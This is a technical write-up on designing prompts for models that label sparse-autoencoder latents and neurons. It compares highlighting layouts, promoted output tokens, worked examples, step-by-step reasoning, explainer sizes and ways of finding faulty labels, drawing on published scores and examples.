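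Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to describe such latents poorly. Longer contexts would mean showing fewer examples or paying for a much stronger explainer, and they left the problem for later work. A reasonable compromise is to label everything with 32-token contexts, then retry the failures with ten contexts of 128 tokens, which total 1,280 tokens, the same amount of text as in the default prompt. The test contexts also have to be longer, because a scorer given only 32 tokens can't check a label that depends on text a hundred tokens back.

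### Where the peak sits

Whoever writes the prompt must also choose where the token with the highest activation falls in each context. In an ordinary language model like GPT-2 or Gemma 2, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so later text can't have caused the peak. Later text can still help by completing a word that the tokenizer has split, or by showing what the subject model may have been predicting.

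Paulo and colleagues allow the active tokens to be anywhere in the context. If the peak is equally likely to fall on any of 32 positions, 31% of contexts have fewer than ten tokens before it. If a latent depends on a word ten tokens back, those contexts would not include that word. Putting the peak at the 24th position leaves 23 tokens before it and eight after it.

Choosing where the peak activation falls in an excerpt requires the full text from the collection stage. A program that cuts the corpus into fixed 32-token blocks and keeps the blocks where a unit fires cannot change the peak's position within the block. A program that stores the positions of activations in 256-token windows can cut each excerpt to place the peak as needed, except when the unit fires near the start of a window and too little text precedes it.

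### Which tokens to mark

In the idiom example, the threshold changes what the latent appears to mean. Marking every token with an activation above zero gives "she was <<under the weather all>> week", which includes a word outside the idiom. Marking tokens above 70% of the context's peak leaves only "weather", which suggests a latent about rain and sunshine. A threshold of 30% marks exactly "under the weather".

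EleutherAI makes such a threshold optional and sets it as a share of each example's peak, using 70% in one demonstration on a small Pythia model. If the threshold were instead 30% of the unit's overall maximum, a unit with a maximum of 9.2 would have a threshold of about 2.8, and a context that peaks at 2 would have no marks. A threshold relative to each context avoids this but makes weak contexts look as strong as the others, which is another reason to give one number per context.

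The threshold matters most for units that fire on much of the text. In Bricken and colleagues' study, the average neuron was active on 46% of tokens, or about 15 in a 32-token context. If those 15 tokens form eight separate groups, the double-angle layout with values needs about 170 tokens for the context, against 128 for one token per line. The marks also stop being informative, because half the sentence is inside brackets. Setting the threshold at half the peak activation would restore some contrast. If the remaining tokens still look unrelated, the unit may be best explained by its effect on the output, in which case marking the input differently won't help much.

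For sparse latents, a threshold of 10% to 30% of the context's peak activation is a sensible start. It drops weak activations like the one on "all" but keeps phrases intact. None of the groups discussed here has published scores for different thresholds, so this advice is based on examples like the one above.

### Fragments, spaces and other scripts

Tokens often don't match words. If a latent fires on the "Sho" of "Shooting", marking the exact token gives "<<Sho>>oting", which the explainer may have trouble reading as a word. Marking the whole word makes it easier to read but doesn't show which part of the word the latent fires on.

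Each option suits a different kind of latent. If a latent about sport happens to peak on the first piece of "Shooting", the explainer needs the whole word. Paulo and colleagues also found a latent that activates on text about buffers, but its weaker contexts include "buffet", "rebuffs", "buffeted" and the goalkeeper Buffon, which share only a string of letters. If the tokenizer separates that string, marking the fragment shows the explainer what the words have in common, while marking whole words encourages it to look for a shared meaning. Marking the word in the text and listing the fragment after it keeps both kinds of evidence and adds a few tokens.

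Spaces and line breaks need care because readers can't see them. For example, a latent may fire on "stop" only when a space comes before it. When a latent fires on a line break, the brackets around the token look empty. The one-per-line layout has a worse problem, because a raw line break splits the token from its value. Writing the line break as a visible code, such as "\n", solves both problems. Runs of spaces, which are common in program code, need a similar code with a count.

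Tokenizers that work on bytes can split one Chinese character or emoji into two or three tokens, none of which is valid text alone. If these tokens are printed separately, they appear as replacement symbols, and the explainer may describe the latent as firing on corrupted text. The program should join the tokens before printing them and assign the whole character their highest activation.

The marks can also appear in the text being marked. Square brackets are common in code and academic citations, so Lee and colleagues' layout would be confusing for a latent that fires on citation numbers. Double angle brackets are rarer in prose but are an operator in C++. A program can count how often candidate marks occur in the corpus and pick a pair that never does. Explainers sometimes treat the marks as part of the pattern, and Paulo and colleagues tell theirs not to mention them in the label.

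### Neuronpedia's lists

Some Neuronpedia layouts replace the marked sentence with lists. One label on the site contains the explainer's reasoning as well as its answer, which reveals the input. The input consists of four lists: the tokens with the highest activation, the tokens directly after them, the output tokens that the unit promotes, and the texts themselves.

Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* shows 24 tokens around each peak, names the peak token and adds the ten most promoted output tokens. It is an attempt to reproduce the method Anthropic used to label the features in its attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features in a model influence one another. A simpler version, *np_max-act*, leaves out the promoted tokens. Neuronpedia also offers two versions of OpenAI's token-and-value layout. The first, *oai_token-act-pair*, uses the default prompts, and the second, *np_token-act-pair-logits*,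 adds promoted tokens.

In the published reasoning, the first two lists have six entries each. Matched in order, they fit the six texts:

| Peak token | Next token | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|
| `itt` | `in` | "melittin antimicrobial peptide" |
| `of` | `EGF` | "high concentration of EGF" |
| `to` | `study` | "was aimed to study the effect" |
| `Q` | `:` | "Q: Download a zip archive" |
| `Sho` | `oting` | "Shooting at the 2012 Summer Paralympics" |
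| `Pak` | `Tong` | "Pak Tong-chun" |

The explainer matched them wrongly. It paired "of" with both "EGF" and "study", and "to" with the colon and "oting". It treated the "in" that ends "melittin" as a preposition, and placed "itt" in "Acinetobacter", which doesn't contain those letters. After several attempts, its final explanation was that the unit detects the beginnings of phrases and names.

That idea may be no worse than any other, since the six texts have little in common. Writing each pair together, or marking the peak inside its text, would still avoid the errors, because the explainer would have nothing to match up. The lists also reduce every context to one active token. For the idiom latent, they would show "weather" followed by "all", without showing that the latent also fires on "under the".

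### Promoted output tokens

The list of promoted tokens adds information that the contexts lack. If *d* is a latent's decoder direction and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, which turns the subject model's final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then

$$s = W_U d$$

gives the direct effect of the latent on each token's score. The labeller lists the tokens with the highest entries of *s*. The calculation needs no text, but it ignores everything that later layers do with the latent, so it is usually more informative near the end of the model.

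EleutherAI describes a case where the list of promoted tokens helped the explainer label a latent in Pythia. The latent fired on function words and punctuation marks, and the explainer found no pattern in the text around them. Given the promoted tokens, which were "her", "she", "herself" and similar words, the explainer revised its answer to cover female pronouns. EleutherAI considers "this feature promotes gendered pronouns" the true description. The standard tests are poorly suited to such a label, because the scorer has to work out from the preceding text whether the subject model would favour a gendered pronoun next.

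The list did not help with the unit that had the six unrelated texts. It included "spotless", the Spanish "distinta", the Hindi "कई", and "さまざ", which is a Japanese word missing its last character. The explainer returned to the list several times before it stopped using it. Ten extra tokens add almost no reading, but they give a weak explainer another chance to find a false pattern.

Paulo and colleagues use a different layout to describe a latent's effects. They cut each context at the first token where the latent fires, strengthen the latent in the subject model, and list the next tokens whose probability rises most. One worked example in their prompt ends with "claims for accounts with" and lists "one" (+0.1), "more" (+0.02) and "10" (+0.01). The label for this example and two similar ones is "numbers". The explainer sees ten such contexts per latent. This method takes extra runs of the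 subject model, but its results include the effects of later layers and show whether the latent has the same effect in different contexts.

### Prompts made of images

The same choices arise for models that process images. A latent has an activation on each patch of an image, and a vision-language model acts as the explainer, receiving the images that activate the latent most strongly. The prompt can include these images unaltered, with the inactive patches hidden, or with a heat map over the active patches. Hiding patches is roughly like listing the active tokens without their sentence, and adding a heat map is roughly like giving the full sentence with activation values.

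Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, compared masks with heat maps. They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on the image encoders of two vision-language models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B, and gave each model the top five images for every latent. They also tried steering, giving the model a blank white image, adding the latent's direction to the encoder's activations, and asking what the image showed. In a combined method, they steered the encoder while giving the model the top images.

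The table shows two of their scores for latents from a middle layer. For the overlap score, a segmentation model outlines whatever the label describes. The score is the area shared by this outline and the latent's active patches, divided by the total area the two cover together. For the ranking score, an image generator draws pictures from the label. The score is the probability that one of these pictures activates the latent more than a random photograph does, with 0.5 being chance.

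| Prompt | Overlap, Gemma 3 | Ranking, Gemma 3 | Overlap, InternVL3 | Ranking, InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top images, masked | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.224 | 0.768 |
| Top images, heat map | 0.198 | 0.791 | 0.201 | 0.775 |
| Steering, blank image | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.220 | 0.655 |
| Masked and steering | 0.216 | 0.788 | 0.228 | 0.823 |
| Heat map and steering | 0.203 | 0.838 | 0.203 | 0.833 |

Masks gave better overlap, and heat maps gave better ranking. The heat maps' advantage in ranking was only 0.007 for InternVL3 but 0.068 for Gemma 3, so presentation can still matter with an explainer from 2025, at least for images.

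The two scores probably disagree because heat maps lead the explainer to describe the whole scene. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, the description obtained by steering one latent was a cluster of thin branches with berries, but the explainer wrote "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" from the top images. A segmentation model given the bird label is likely to outline the bird, which lowers the overlap. An image generator given that label will also draw the branch, and the branch can activate the latent even though the label puts the bird first.

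They looked for this error in the 300 latents where steering and top images differed most in overlap. InternVL3 mistook a background for an animal in 125 cases when given heat maps and in 19 when given masks. Gemma 3 showed a similar gap. These latents were chosen for their extreme differences, so the rate across the whole dictionary should be lower. Some of the bias may come from the explainer itself. Given a blank image and no steering, the largest Gemma 3 model described a bird in flight, while two smaller ones correctly reported white space.

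Masks are therefore better when the label has to identify what the latent responds to within a scene. Adding steering improved the ranking score for both kinds of image but corrected few of the animal labels. In InternVL3, the number of animal labels fell from 125 to 117 with heat maps and from 19 to 13 with masks.

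## Instructing the explainer and choosing the model

Every unit's prompt has the same task description, rules and worked examples, and only the contexts change, so a flaw in the shared text affects every label in the dictionary. How much it harms the labels depends partly on the explainer model.

### The Paulo prompt, part by part

Paulo and colleagues tell the explainer that it is "a meticulous AI researcher" who studies patterns in language, ask it to describe the patterns in a set of texts, and then give it a list of rules. They did not test the rules separately, so the right-hand column of the table is a guess at what each part of the prompt prevents, based on its wording.

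| Part of the prompt | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Role and task | The explainer answers a question that appears in one of the texts |
| Key to the brackets and values | It treats the brackets as part of the original punctuation |
| Permission to ignore uninformative examples | It stretches the label to cover one stray context |
| Summarise patterns instead of giving example tokens | An idiom latent gets the label "moon, cows, eye" |
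| No mention of the brackets | The label describes "words between delimiters" |
| No lists of possible interpretations | The label is three guesses joined by "or" |
| Short and concise | The label is a paragraph |
| Last line starts with "[interpretation]:" | A program can't separate the label from the text before it |

The rule against lists also protects the scores, because a label that joins three guesses with "or" applies wherever any one of them does and so tends to be too broad.

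An explainer allowed to ignore examples may miss the rarer meanings of a unit that has several. If a meaning accounts for 5% of firings, a random sample of 40 contexts will contain about two examples of it, and the explainer may dismiss both as uninformative.

The fixed last line matters most when the explainer writes something before its answer. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* prompt has few instructions and is intended for stronger models. One of the 20 recent labels on its page is a long passage of reasoning by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that stops at "Let's reconsider". A program that required a marked last line could have rejected this output and tried again.

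Small models often fail to produce the required format. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which presents a framework for evaluating labels, reports a test in which several models rated how strongly a text expressed a concept. Llama 3.2 1B gave a valid answer only 8.8% of the time, compared with 72.2% for the 3B model, 82.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and 88.3% for a compressed Llama 3.3 70B. Rating is a different task from explaining, but a pipeline has to parse the answers to both, and it should count the answers it can't parse.

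The Paulo prompt also gives the explainer no way to report that it found no pattern, so it has to write a label even for a latent that points in an arbitrary direction. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025), a study of small trained additions to a model's weights, has GPT-5 mini grade each unit after explaining it. A grade of 0 means one clear meaning, 1 means a broad or noisy pattern that still fits every example, and 2 means several meanings. The grade adds only about one token to the output, but it can't replace a test because the explainer bases it on the same examples as the label.

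The same prompt has a useful rule for units that always fire on one token. The explainer should name the token and state whether the unit represents it only in a specific context, which distinguishes "the word stop" from "stop after don't or won't". The paper's hand-picked selection of labels includes 'Fires on "closed" in mathematical topology contexts'.

### Rules about length and wording

Neuronpedia's newer prompts are designed to produce much shorter labels. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, explains that chat training teaches models to answer in full sentences, which take too long to read and don't fit in a crowded diagram. If the top token in every text is "story", an older prompt would usually produce a label like "tokens related to the word 'story'". Lin's prompt lists padding phrases to avoid and gives examples of concise answers, and a program then tidies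 the output. One latent's label shrank from 23 words to "sounds".

The rules of the prompt for stronger models are visible in reasoning that explainers have left in their published labels:

- Use 3 to 20 words, and be specific.
- Don't begin with "this neuron detects" or "words related to".
- Don't use the words "tokens" or "patterns".
- Find a pattern instead of listing tokens.
- Use capitals only for proper nouns.

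Another rule allows the explanation to be a single word, which contradicts the three-word minimum. Nine of the 20 labels on the prompt's page, including "hound", "through" and "M", have fewer than three words. Three others are lists of words, such as "Mistborn, Stature, blowers".

The minimum length can also make a good label worse. In one case on Neuronpedia, the explainer arrived at "Celtic languages", flagged it as only two words, and turned to "Welsh, Gaelic, Irish, Breton" as a possible replacement. In another, the top token was always "fact", in texts that included "factories", "factsheets" and "fact-checking". The string "fact" fully describes those examples, but the explainer rejected two-word answers as too short and favoured '"fact" followed by common word parts', a longer label that adds little information.

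Labels can also be too short. Puri and colleagues describe a unit for the expression "under someone's belt" that was labeled "belt". The label did well on natural text but was too vague for a model to write new sentences that activated the unit. A reader would probably think of clothing. A better length rule is to name the trigger and add the setting only if the unit needs one. The label for this unit would then be 'the idiom "under one's belt"'.

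### What worked examples teach

A worked example shows the explainer a set of contexts from another unit along with a sample explanation. This demonstrates the format, but the explainer can also copy the sample's length, level of detail and mistakes.

One of the examples in the Paulo prompt has three contexts with idioms in them. The table shows the activation values on each idiom.

| Idiom | Values | Highest | Average |
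|---|---|---|---|
| over the moon | 5, 6, 9 | 9 | 6.7 |
| till the cows come home | 5, 5, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 6.8 |
| than meets the eye | 5, 7, 6, 8 | 8 | 6.5 |

The model answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". The part about positive sentiment has little support, because if half of all idioms appeared in positive text, three random contexts would all be positive one time in eight.

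In the version with step-by-step reasoning, the sample reasoning starts by identifying the idioms. It then includes a question about whether any patterns were missed, and the answer is the positive sentiment. This teaches the explainer to look for one more property after it has a good answer. The sample reasoning also includes the claim that activations are highest for the more common idioms, the first and the third. The values don't support this, since the second idiom has the highest average and the same peak as the third.

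Paulo and colleagues print eight finished labels for latents that fire on a sample sentence, and six have a similar shape, with a remark containing "often" after the main pattern. One is about pronouns, "often used as subjects or objects in sentences", which is true of pronouns in general and helps neither a reader nor a scorer. The two labels without such a remark score higher on average on both tests. Eight labels are too few to show that the worked example is at fault, and an explainer may hedge more on difficult latents, but these remarks are easy to look for in a trial run.

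Explainers also deliberately copy the style of examples in the prompt. In its reasoning about "fact", the explainer on Neuronpedia wrote that the prompt's example explanation was "unique words" and that its own output should be similar. If it quoted the prompt correctly, the example is vague and shorter than the rules allow.

Varied examples reduce this risk. One example's answer could be a single token, another's a token in a particular setting, a third's a broad topic, and a fourth's two unrelated meanings. The example answers should contain no unnecessary clauses. After a trial run, searching the labels for phrases from the examples is a quick way to detect copying. If "positive sentiment" appears in 5% of labels for technical text, it probably came from the prompt.

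### Step-by-step reasoning

Models do better on many tasks when they reason in writing before answering, so EleutherAI tried this for labelling in 2024. It had Llama 3 70B list a few interesting tokens, describe what the texts shared, list the output tokens that the latent promotes, and then write a label. The explainer tended to overthink and focus on irrelevant details, and its labels became vaguer. EleutherAI suggested that the model's size and its compression to fewer bits might have caused this.

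Paulo and colleagues, most of them also at EleutherAI, repeated the test with Llama 3.1 70B. The table gives medians and interquartile ranges.

| Score | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) |
| Detection | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) | 0.73 (0.61–0.85) |
| Embedding | 0.68 (0.57–0.80) | 0.65 (0.55–0.75) |

They describe the effect of reasoning as a slight increase in their appendix, but none of the scores increased in these figures. The drop in the embedding score is consistent with vaguer labels, though this is the least reliable of the three scores. Reasoning also made labelling much slower, so they left it out of their main experiments.

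In both tests, Llama models imitated a thought process written into the prompt. Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models trained to work through a problem before answering. These models are often better at dropping a bad hypothesis, but the Llama results don't show whether that kind of reasoning helps.

The evidence on reasoning models is mostly anecdotal. *SAEExplainer* reports that GPT-5 wrote a label about third-person singular verbs for a latent that actually responds to "Hates" in film titles. On Neuronpedia, a label by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, reads "3 – TOP_POSITIVE_LOGITS mostly photography terms → photo captions". Here "photo captions" is a usable label, and the rest is reasoning that refers to a list in the prompt.

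Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's unfinished reasoning looks much like the overthinking that EleutherAI described. For a unit whose peak tokens included "Lookout", "something", "locked" and "time", the explainer proposed that the unit detects declarations, rejected this as too abstract, and moved on to "Entity + Specification", which is no more concrete. But Flash-Lite is a small model, and readers see its reasoning only when something has gone wrong, so these cases provide little evidence about typical performance.

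None of these examples compares the same model with and without reasoning. Until someone runs that test, a sensible approach is to give a reasoning model the rules and the fixed last line, leave out the list of steps, and check on a sample whether reasoning improves the scores enough to justify its cost.

### Promoted output tokens as extra evidence

Giving the explainer a list of the output tokens that a latent promotes, computed as $s = W_U d$, corrected the label of the Pythia latent that promotes "her" and "she". But extra information of this kind did not significantly raise EleutherAI's average scores, which are based on where a latent fires rather than on its effect on the output.

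Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested both sides. They used labels that GPT-4o mini wrote from three kinds of evidence:

- the contexts that activate the unit most strongly;
- the 50 tokens that the unit promotes most and the 50 that it suppresses most;
- the 20 tokens at each end of the list of changes when they amplified the unit on 32 random prompts.

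For the second kind, they apply the subject model's final normalisation layer before the unembedding matrix:

$$s = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d)$$

Normalisation rescales the vector, which doesn't affect the order of the tokens, but the layer's learned weights can change it because they amplify some dimensions more than others. The subject model applies the same weights before it predicts a token, so this version is closer to what the model computes.

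In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the label passed if the first group had the higher average activation. In the output test, a judge saw three sets of text, one generated with the unit amplified and two with other units amplified. The judge had to pick the set that matched the label, which random guessing would get right one time in three.

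Labels from activating contexts usually did better on the input test, and labels from output tokens did better on the output test. For latents in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, labels from contexts passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for labels from the promoted and suppressed tokens and 54.9% for labels from the tokens that changed under amplification. Combining input and output evidence worked best, and for Gemma 2 it beat the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests.

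In one of their examples, a unit fires on text about competition in business and finance, and promotes words about war. Either kind of evidence alone would give an incomplete label, but together they suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

The improvement on the input test seems to conflict with EleutherAI's result. This may be because the combined prompts contained only five activating sentences, so the output tokens could add more information than they would alongside 40 contexts. The tests also differ, since a label can pass the input test without being precise enough to do well on detection.

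Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried three ways of combining the evidence: putting all the raw data in one prompt, joining the finished labels end to end, and having a language model summarise those labels. The summaries did worse than the other two.

Lin's prompt adds a list of the tokens that come directly after each peak. For one latent in Gemma 2 2B, every token after the peak was "8". With an older prompt that lacked this list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had labeled the latent "citation numbers", while the new prompt produced "say 8". The latent's promoted tokens were unrelated to the number 8, so they would not have helped. For another latent, the promoted tokens were all cities, and the label changed from a mixture of locations, political words and code to "cities".

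Lin acknowledges that a prompt based largely on short lists may miss patterns that extend over longer texts. Showing full contexts as well avoids this. For latents near the end of the model, the explainer could also write two short descriptions, one of what activates the latent and one of what it promotes. The two can then be tested separately, and a wrong guess about the output doesn't spoil a correct description of the input.

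### Explainer size and human labels

Paulo and colleagues compared labels written by two Llama models, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by a human. The table gives medians and interquartile ranges. The human labelled 100 latents, and the simulation scores also cover only 100 latents.

| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 (0.60–0.81) | 0.70 (0.59–0.81) | 0.64 (0.54–0.75) | 0.26 (0.23–0.30) |
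| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) | 0.67 (0.57–0.80) | 0.29 (0.28–0.32) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 (0.68–0.84) | 0.75 (0.65–0.85) | 0.70 (0.58–0.81) | 0.30 (0.28–0.32) |
| Human | 0.75 (0.66–0.85) | 0.74 (0.64–0.85) | 0.71 (0.62–0.81) | 0.36 (0.32–0.39) |

Moving from the 8B to the 70B Llama model raises the fuzzing score by 0.06, twice the gain from showing 40 contexts instead of 10. Switching from the 70B model to Claude barely improves the fuzzing or detection scores. Paulo and colleagues conclude that the benefit of a larger explainer levels off, but they note that they developed their prompt for Llama and that Claude might have done better with a prompt written for it.

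The scorer may also hide some of the difference. If a label makes a subtle distinction that the scorer can't apply, the score won't reflect it. On the same labels, the median fuzzing score is 0.70 with Llama 8B as the scorer and 0.76 with Llama 70B, so a weak scorer loses information.

The human labels match those of the larger models on fuzzing and detection but score at least 0.06 higher on simulation. That gap is several times the expected uncertainty in a median over 100 latents with this spread. Labels score higher on simulation when they identify the exact tokens on which a latent fires, so the human may have been better at identifying them. This gives reason to doubt that the larger models had reached the limit of what a label can achieve.

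In an earlier comparison on GPT-2 latents, EleutherAI found a clearer advantage for Claude 3.5 Sonnet over open models, and broadly similar labels from language models and people. For the human labels, one of the researchers labelled only 35 latents. EleutherAI also notes that people don't necessarily write labels to maximise fuzzing and detection scores, and that a label people find good may need a different test.

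### Newer explainers

Bills and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 failed to explain many of the interesting neurons they found. Explainers have improved much since then, and *SAEExplainer* provides the most useful recent comparison. It tests Neuronpedia labels written by GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 for latents in two layers each of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B. The table gives the average results across the six layers, in per cent.

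| Test | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text activates the latent | 27.4 | 43.0 | 40.5 |
| Input test | 57.3 | 68.2 | 70.6 |
| Output test | 59.2 | 62.2 | 62.5 |

The newer models improve most on the generation test, where a model writes texts from the label and the latent has to fire on them. They gain only about three points on the output test. Claude and GPT-5 score about the same, so which strong explainer is used seems to matter much less than whether the explainer is strong or small. The GPT-4o mini labels are Neuronpedia's defaults, and any difference in prompts would account for part of the gap.

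Claude's labels are also more distinctive. Across 2,000 latents in Llama 3.1 8B, a measure of how often latents with very different directions receive similar labels fell from 15.9% with the default labels to 6.7% with Claude's. This suggests that a better explainer writes fewer labels that can fit many latents equally well, such as "technical terms related to web development and design".

GPT-4o mini is probably a fair stand-in for the explainers of 2024, since Puri and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B rated texts about as well. If the same holds for explaining, newer models can exceed the level where the Paulo scores flattened out, at least on harder tests.

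Another option is to fine-tune a smaller explainer. *SAEExplainer* trains models of 8 to 27 billion parameters to write a label from a latent's direction instead of its contexts, and these models beat GPT-5 on most of the tests. However, the training rewarded labels when texts generated from them activated the latent, so the generation test favours these models. Puri and colleagues found a related problem in an explainer that another group had fine-tuned on labels selected by simulation score. Its labels fitted natural text less well than those written with Puri and colleagues' own prompt, and they attribute this to selecting labels by simulation score.

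Neuronpedia's labels for two neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small show how style changed between model generations. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5 each labeled both neurons, using the same type of prompt.

| Neuron | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "words that indicate personal names or locations" | mentions of a specific NBA player, and runs of repeated numerals |
| 7 | "parts of words and syllables, often found in names and uncommon terms" | text with non-ASCII characters such as accented letters, often in non-English names or encoded strings |

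GPT-5's labels are more specific and easier to prove wrong. For neuron 0, GPT-5 reports two unrelated patterns instead of combining them into one vague phrase. But it doesn't name the basketball player, so a reader couldn't use the label to find a matching text. The focus on a single player may also reflect repeated contexts in the prompt more than what the neuron represents. None of the four labels has a score on the site, so they show a difference in style but can't show which are more accurate.

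Smaller models also produce conflicting explanations. For one early-layer latent in Gemma 2 2B, Gemini 2.0 Flash's explanation was "con" and GPT-4.1 nano's was "science/tech". The displayed text describes a study population as "non-consecutively included", which fits both. Checking whether the latent activates on other words containing "con" in non-scientific text would quickly show which explanation is better.

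Researchers still often choose fast, inexpensive explainers. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) follows the Paulo procedure with Gemini 3 Flash Preview and prompts it for a single concise description. The prompt includes only top-activating contexts, so even a better explainer would have no evidence about weaker activations.

A small trial is the best way to choose an explainer model. Each candidate labels the same 200 latents from the same contexts, and one strong scorer tests all the labels on both near-miss and random contexts. Comparing the candidates' scores on each latent removes most of the variation between latents, which is much larger than the likely difference between explainers. The prompt should also be adjusted for each candidate, since a fixed prompt favours the model it was written for.

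## Finding and repairing bad explanations

Even a good prompt and a strong explainer leave some bad labels in a large dictionary. The right repair depends on the cause. A retry can help if the explainer hit its token limit before finishing its answer, but no prompt will fix the label if a latent's examples have nothing in common.

### Faults in the output

The easiest faults to find are published texts that aren't labels. One is the passage of the explainer's reasoning on Neuronpedia about "Celtic languages". It identifies "Celtic languages and culture" as the best fit, then keeps rechecking the evidence until it cuts off in the middle of a list of Welsh word fragments.

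Another label on Neuronpedia contains reasoning about titles such as "To Kill a Mockingbird". Its last line is a usable answer, "famous titles and their continuation". A program that kept only the last line would repair this label but turn the Celtic one into a fragment.

In a third case on Neuronpedia, the explainer left unfinished reasoning for a latent with no known activations and a firing density of 0.000%. It repeatedly mentioned the word "identifying", which followed only two of the eight peak tokens in its prompt. The explainer must have received some example texts, since it quotes them, but the site shows none that visitors could check the label against.

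Missing activations can also produce a label that describes no pattern. For neuron 2771 in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, Neuronpedia shows GPT-4 Turbo's answer that no specific pattern activates "Neuron 4". The 4 probably comes from the prompt, where this neuron would be fourth after three worked examples. Neuronpedia also lists no known activations for the neuron. If the explainer saw only zeros, its answer was reasonable, but the program should have recorded the label as missing.

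Ambiguous wording is harder to detect, and two careful scorers could test the same ambiguous label differently. According to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, more than 30% of OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to". The label "mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food or only pizza ingredients. The label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether the neuron fires on question marks.

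### Faults in the explainer

An explainer can also write a clear label that misses the pattern. Lee and colleagues describe a neuron in layer 5 of GPT-2 XL that fires on words ending in "amy". With four of their five prompt layouts, GPT-4 identified the spelling pattern. With the layout that only put brackets around active tokens, it wrote "adjectives related to texture", perhaps because the examples included words like "creamy". People rated this label 2.6 out of 5 and the others 4.2 or 4.6.

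Explainers miss meanings too. For a neuron in layer 42, one layout produced "conversational phrases or idioms commonly used in spoken English" and another produced "phrases that indicate levels of performance or effectiveness". People rated these explanations 2.6 and 4.6, respectively. The food latent that received a label about prepositions is a similar case, although the sample of contexts also contributed to that error.

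In both of Lee and colleagues' examples, the same explainer produced a better explanation when it received the same kind of evidence in a different layout. If another attempt can fix a bad explanation, that is a practical sign that the explainer caused the error.

### Faults in the unit

Some latents split a concept at an arbitrary point. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes one latent in Gemma 2 9B that fires on words starting with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state". A second latent fires only on "state". The label "references to 'state'" is accurate for the second latent and looks fine until someone compares the two latents. Anyone who used the first latent to detect words starting with "sta" would miss "state", one of the most common.

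Other latents have no pattern that anyone can find. For latent 582 in the same dictionary, several explainers agreed on "careful examination of records". An expert who couldn't find a concept in the examples rejected this explanation after checking it against them, because several didn't match.

### How common the faults are

DECODE is an interactive tool for sorting latents by fault. Kim and colleagues used it on all 16,384 latents of an SAE for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Each latent has three labels, from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each label has scores for fuzzing, detection and embedding similarity.

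Three interpretability researchers each used the tool for about two hours. They sorted some latents by hand, and a classifier trained on their decisions sorted the rest. The table gives each researcher's final counts, with the number sorted by hand in brackets.

| Category | What is wrong | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | Nothing | 8,403 (41) | 7,567 (40) | 7,319 (61) |
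| Noisy activation | The examples share no pattern | 7,123 (16) | 7,369 (20) | 7,613 (25) |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a shared spelling or word form | 70 (3) | 1,187 (6) | 820 (4) |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic or tone | 731 (2) | 243 (3) | 590 (2) |
| Incoherent splitting | Two latents divide a concept arbitrarily | 57 (26) | 18 (16) | 42 (14) |

By these counts, about half the latents have good labels and 43% to 46% are noisy. The explainer is at fault for only 5% to 9% of latents. If that's right, better prompts would repair few of the bad labels, and fixing most of the others would require a better SAE.

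The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the classifier made nearly all of the decisions. Kim and colleagues checked the decisions against a reference set of 233 latents, which one of the team sorted with help from Claude Opus 4.8. They used macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each category and averages the results across categories. A perfect score is 1. The experts' manual decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. The counts for the smaller categories are also unstable. For example, the count for missed syntax ranges from 70 to 1,187.

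The share of noisy latents is more consistent across experts, but the noisy category may be too broad. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that latents with several meanings, or with a clear effect on the output, may belong in a separate category. Some latents may also have patterns that neither the experts nor these fairly small explainers detected.

A rule based only on automatic scores and similarity thresholds recognised 10% of noisy latents and misclassified 58% as well-explained, whereas the experts, with the classifier's help, recognised 67% to 87%. The rule was better than the experts at recognising good labels, so its macro-F1 of 0.36 was close to their 0.37 to 0.41. Combining all three experts' decisions raised macro-F1 to 0.62, mainly because together they had made decisions by hand on more latents.

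### When explainers agree

DECODE also measures how far the three explainers agree. It splits their labels into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. The consensus score is

$$C = \frac{1}{3}\sum_k \frac{E_k - 1}{2}\,w_k$$

where $E_k$ is the number of explainers with a phrase in group *k*, and $w_k$ is the total weight of the group's phrases. Each explainer has a weight of 1, divided equally among its phrases. A group from a single explainer adds nothing.

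Suppose GPT and Gemini each write one phrase about missing things, while Llama writes one such phrase and another about legal documents. The shared group has a weight of 2.5, so *C* is 0.83. If Gemini had written about errors instead, the shared group would have two explainers and a weight of 1.5, and *C* would be 0.25.

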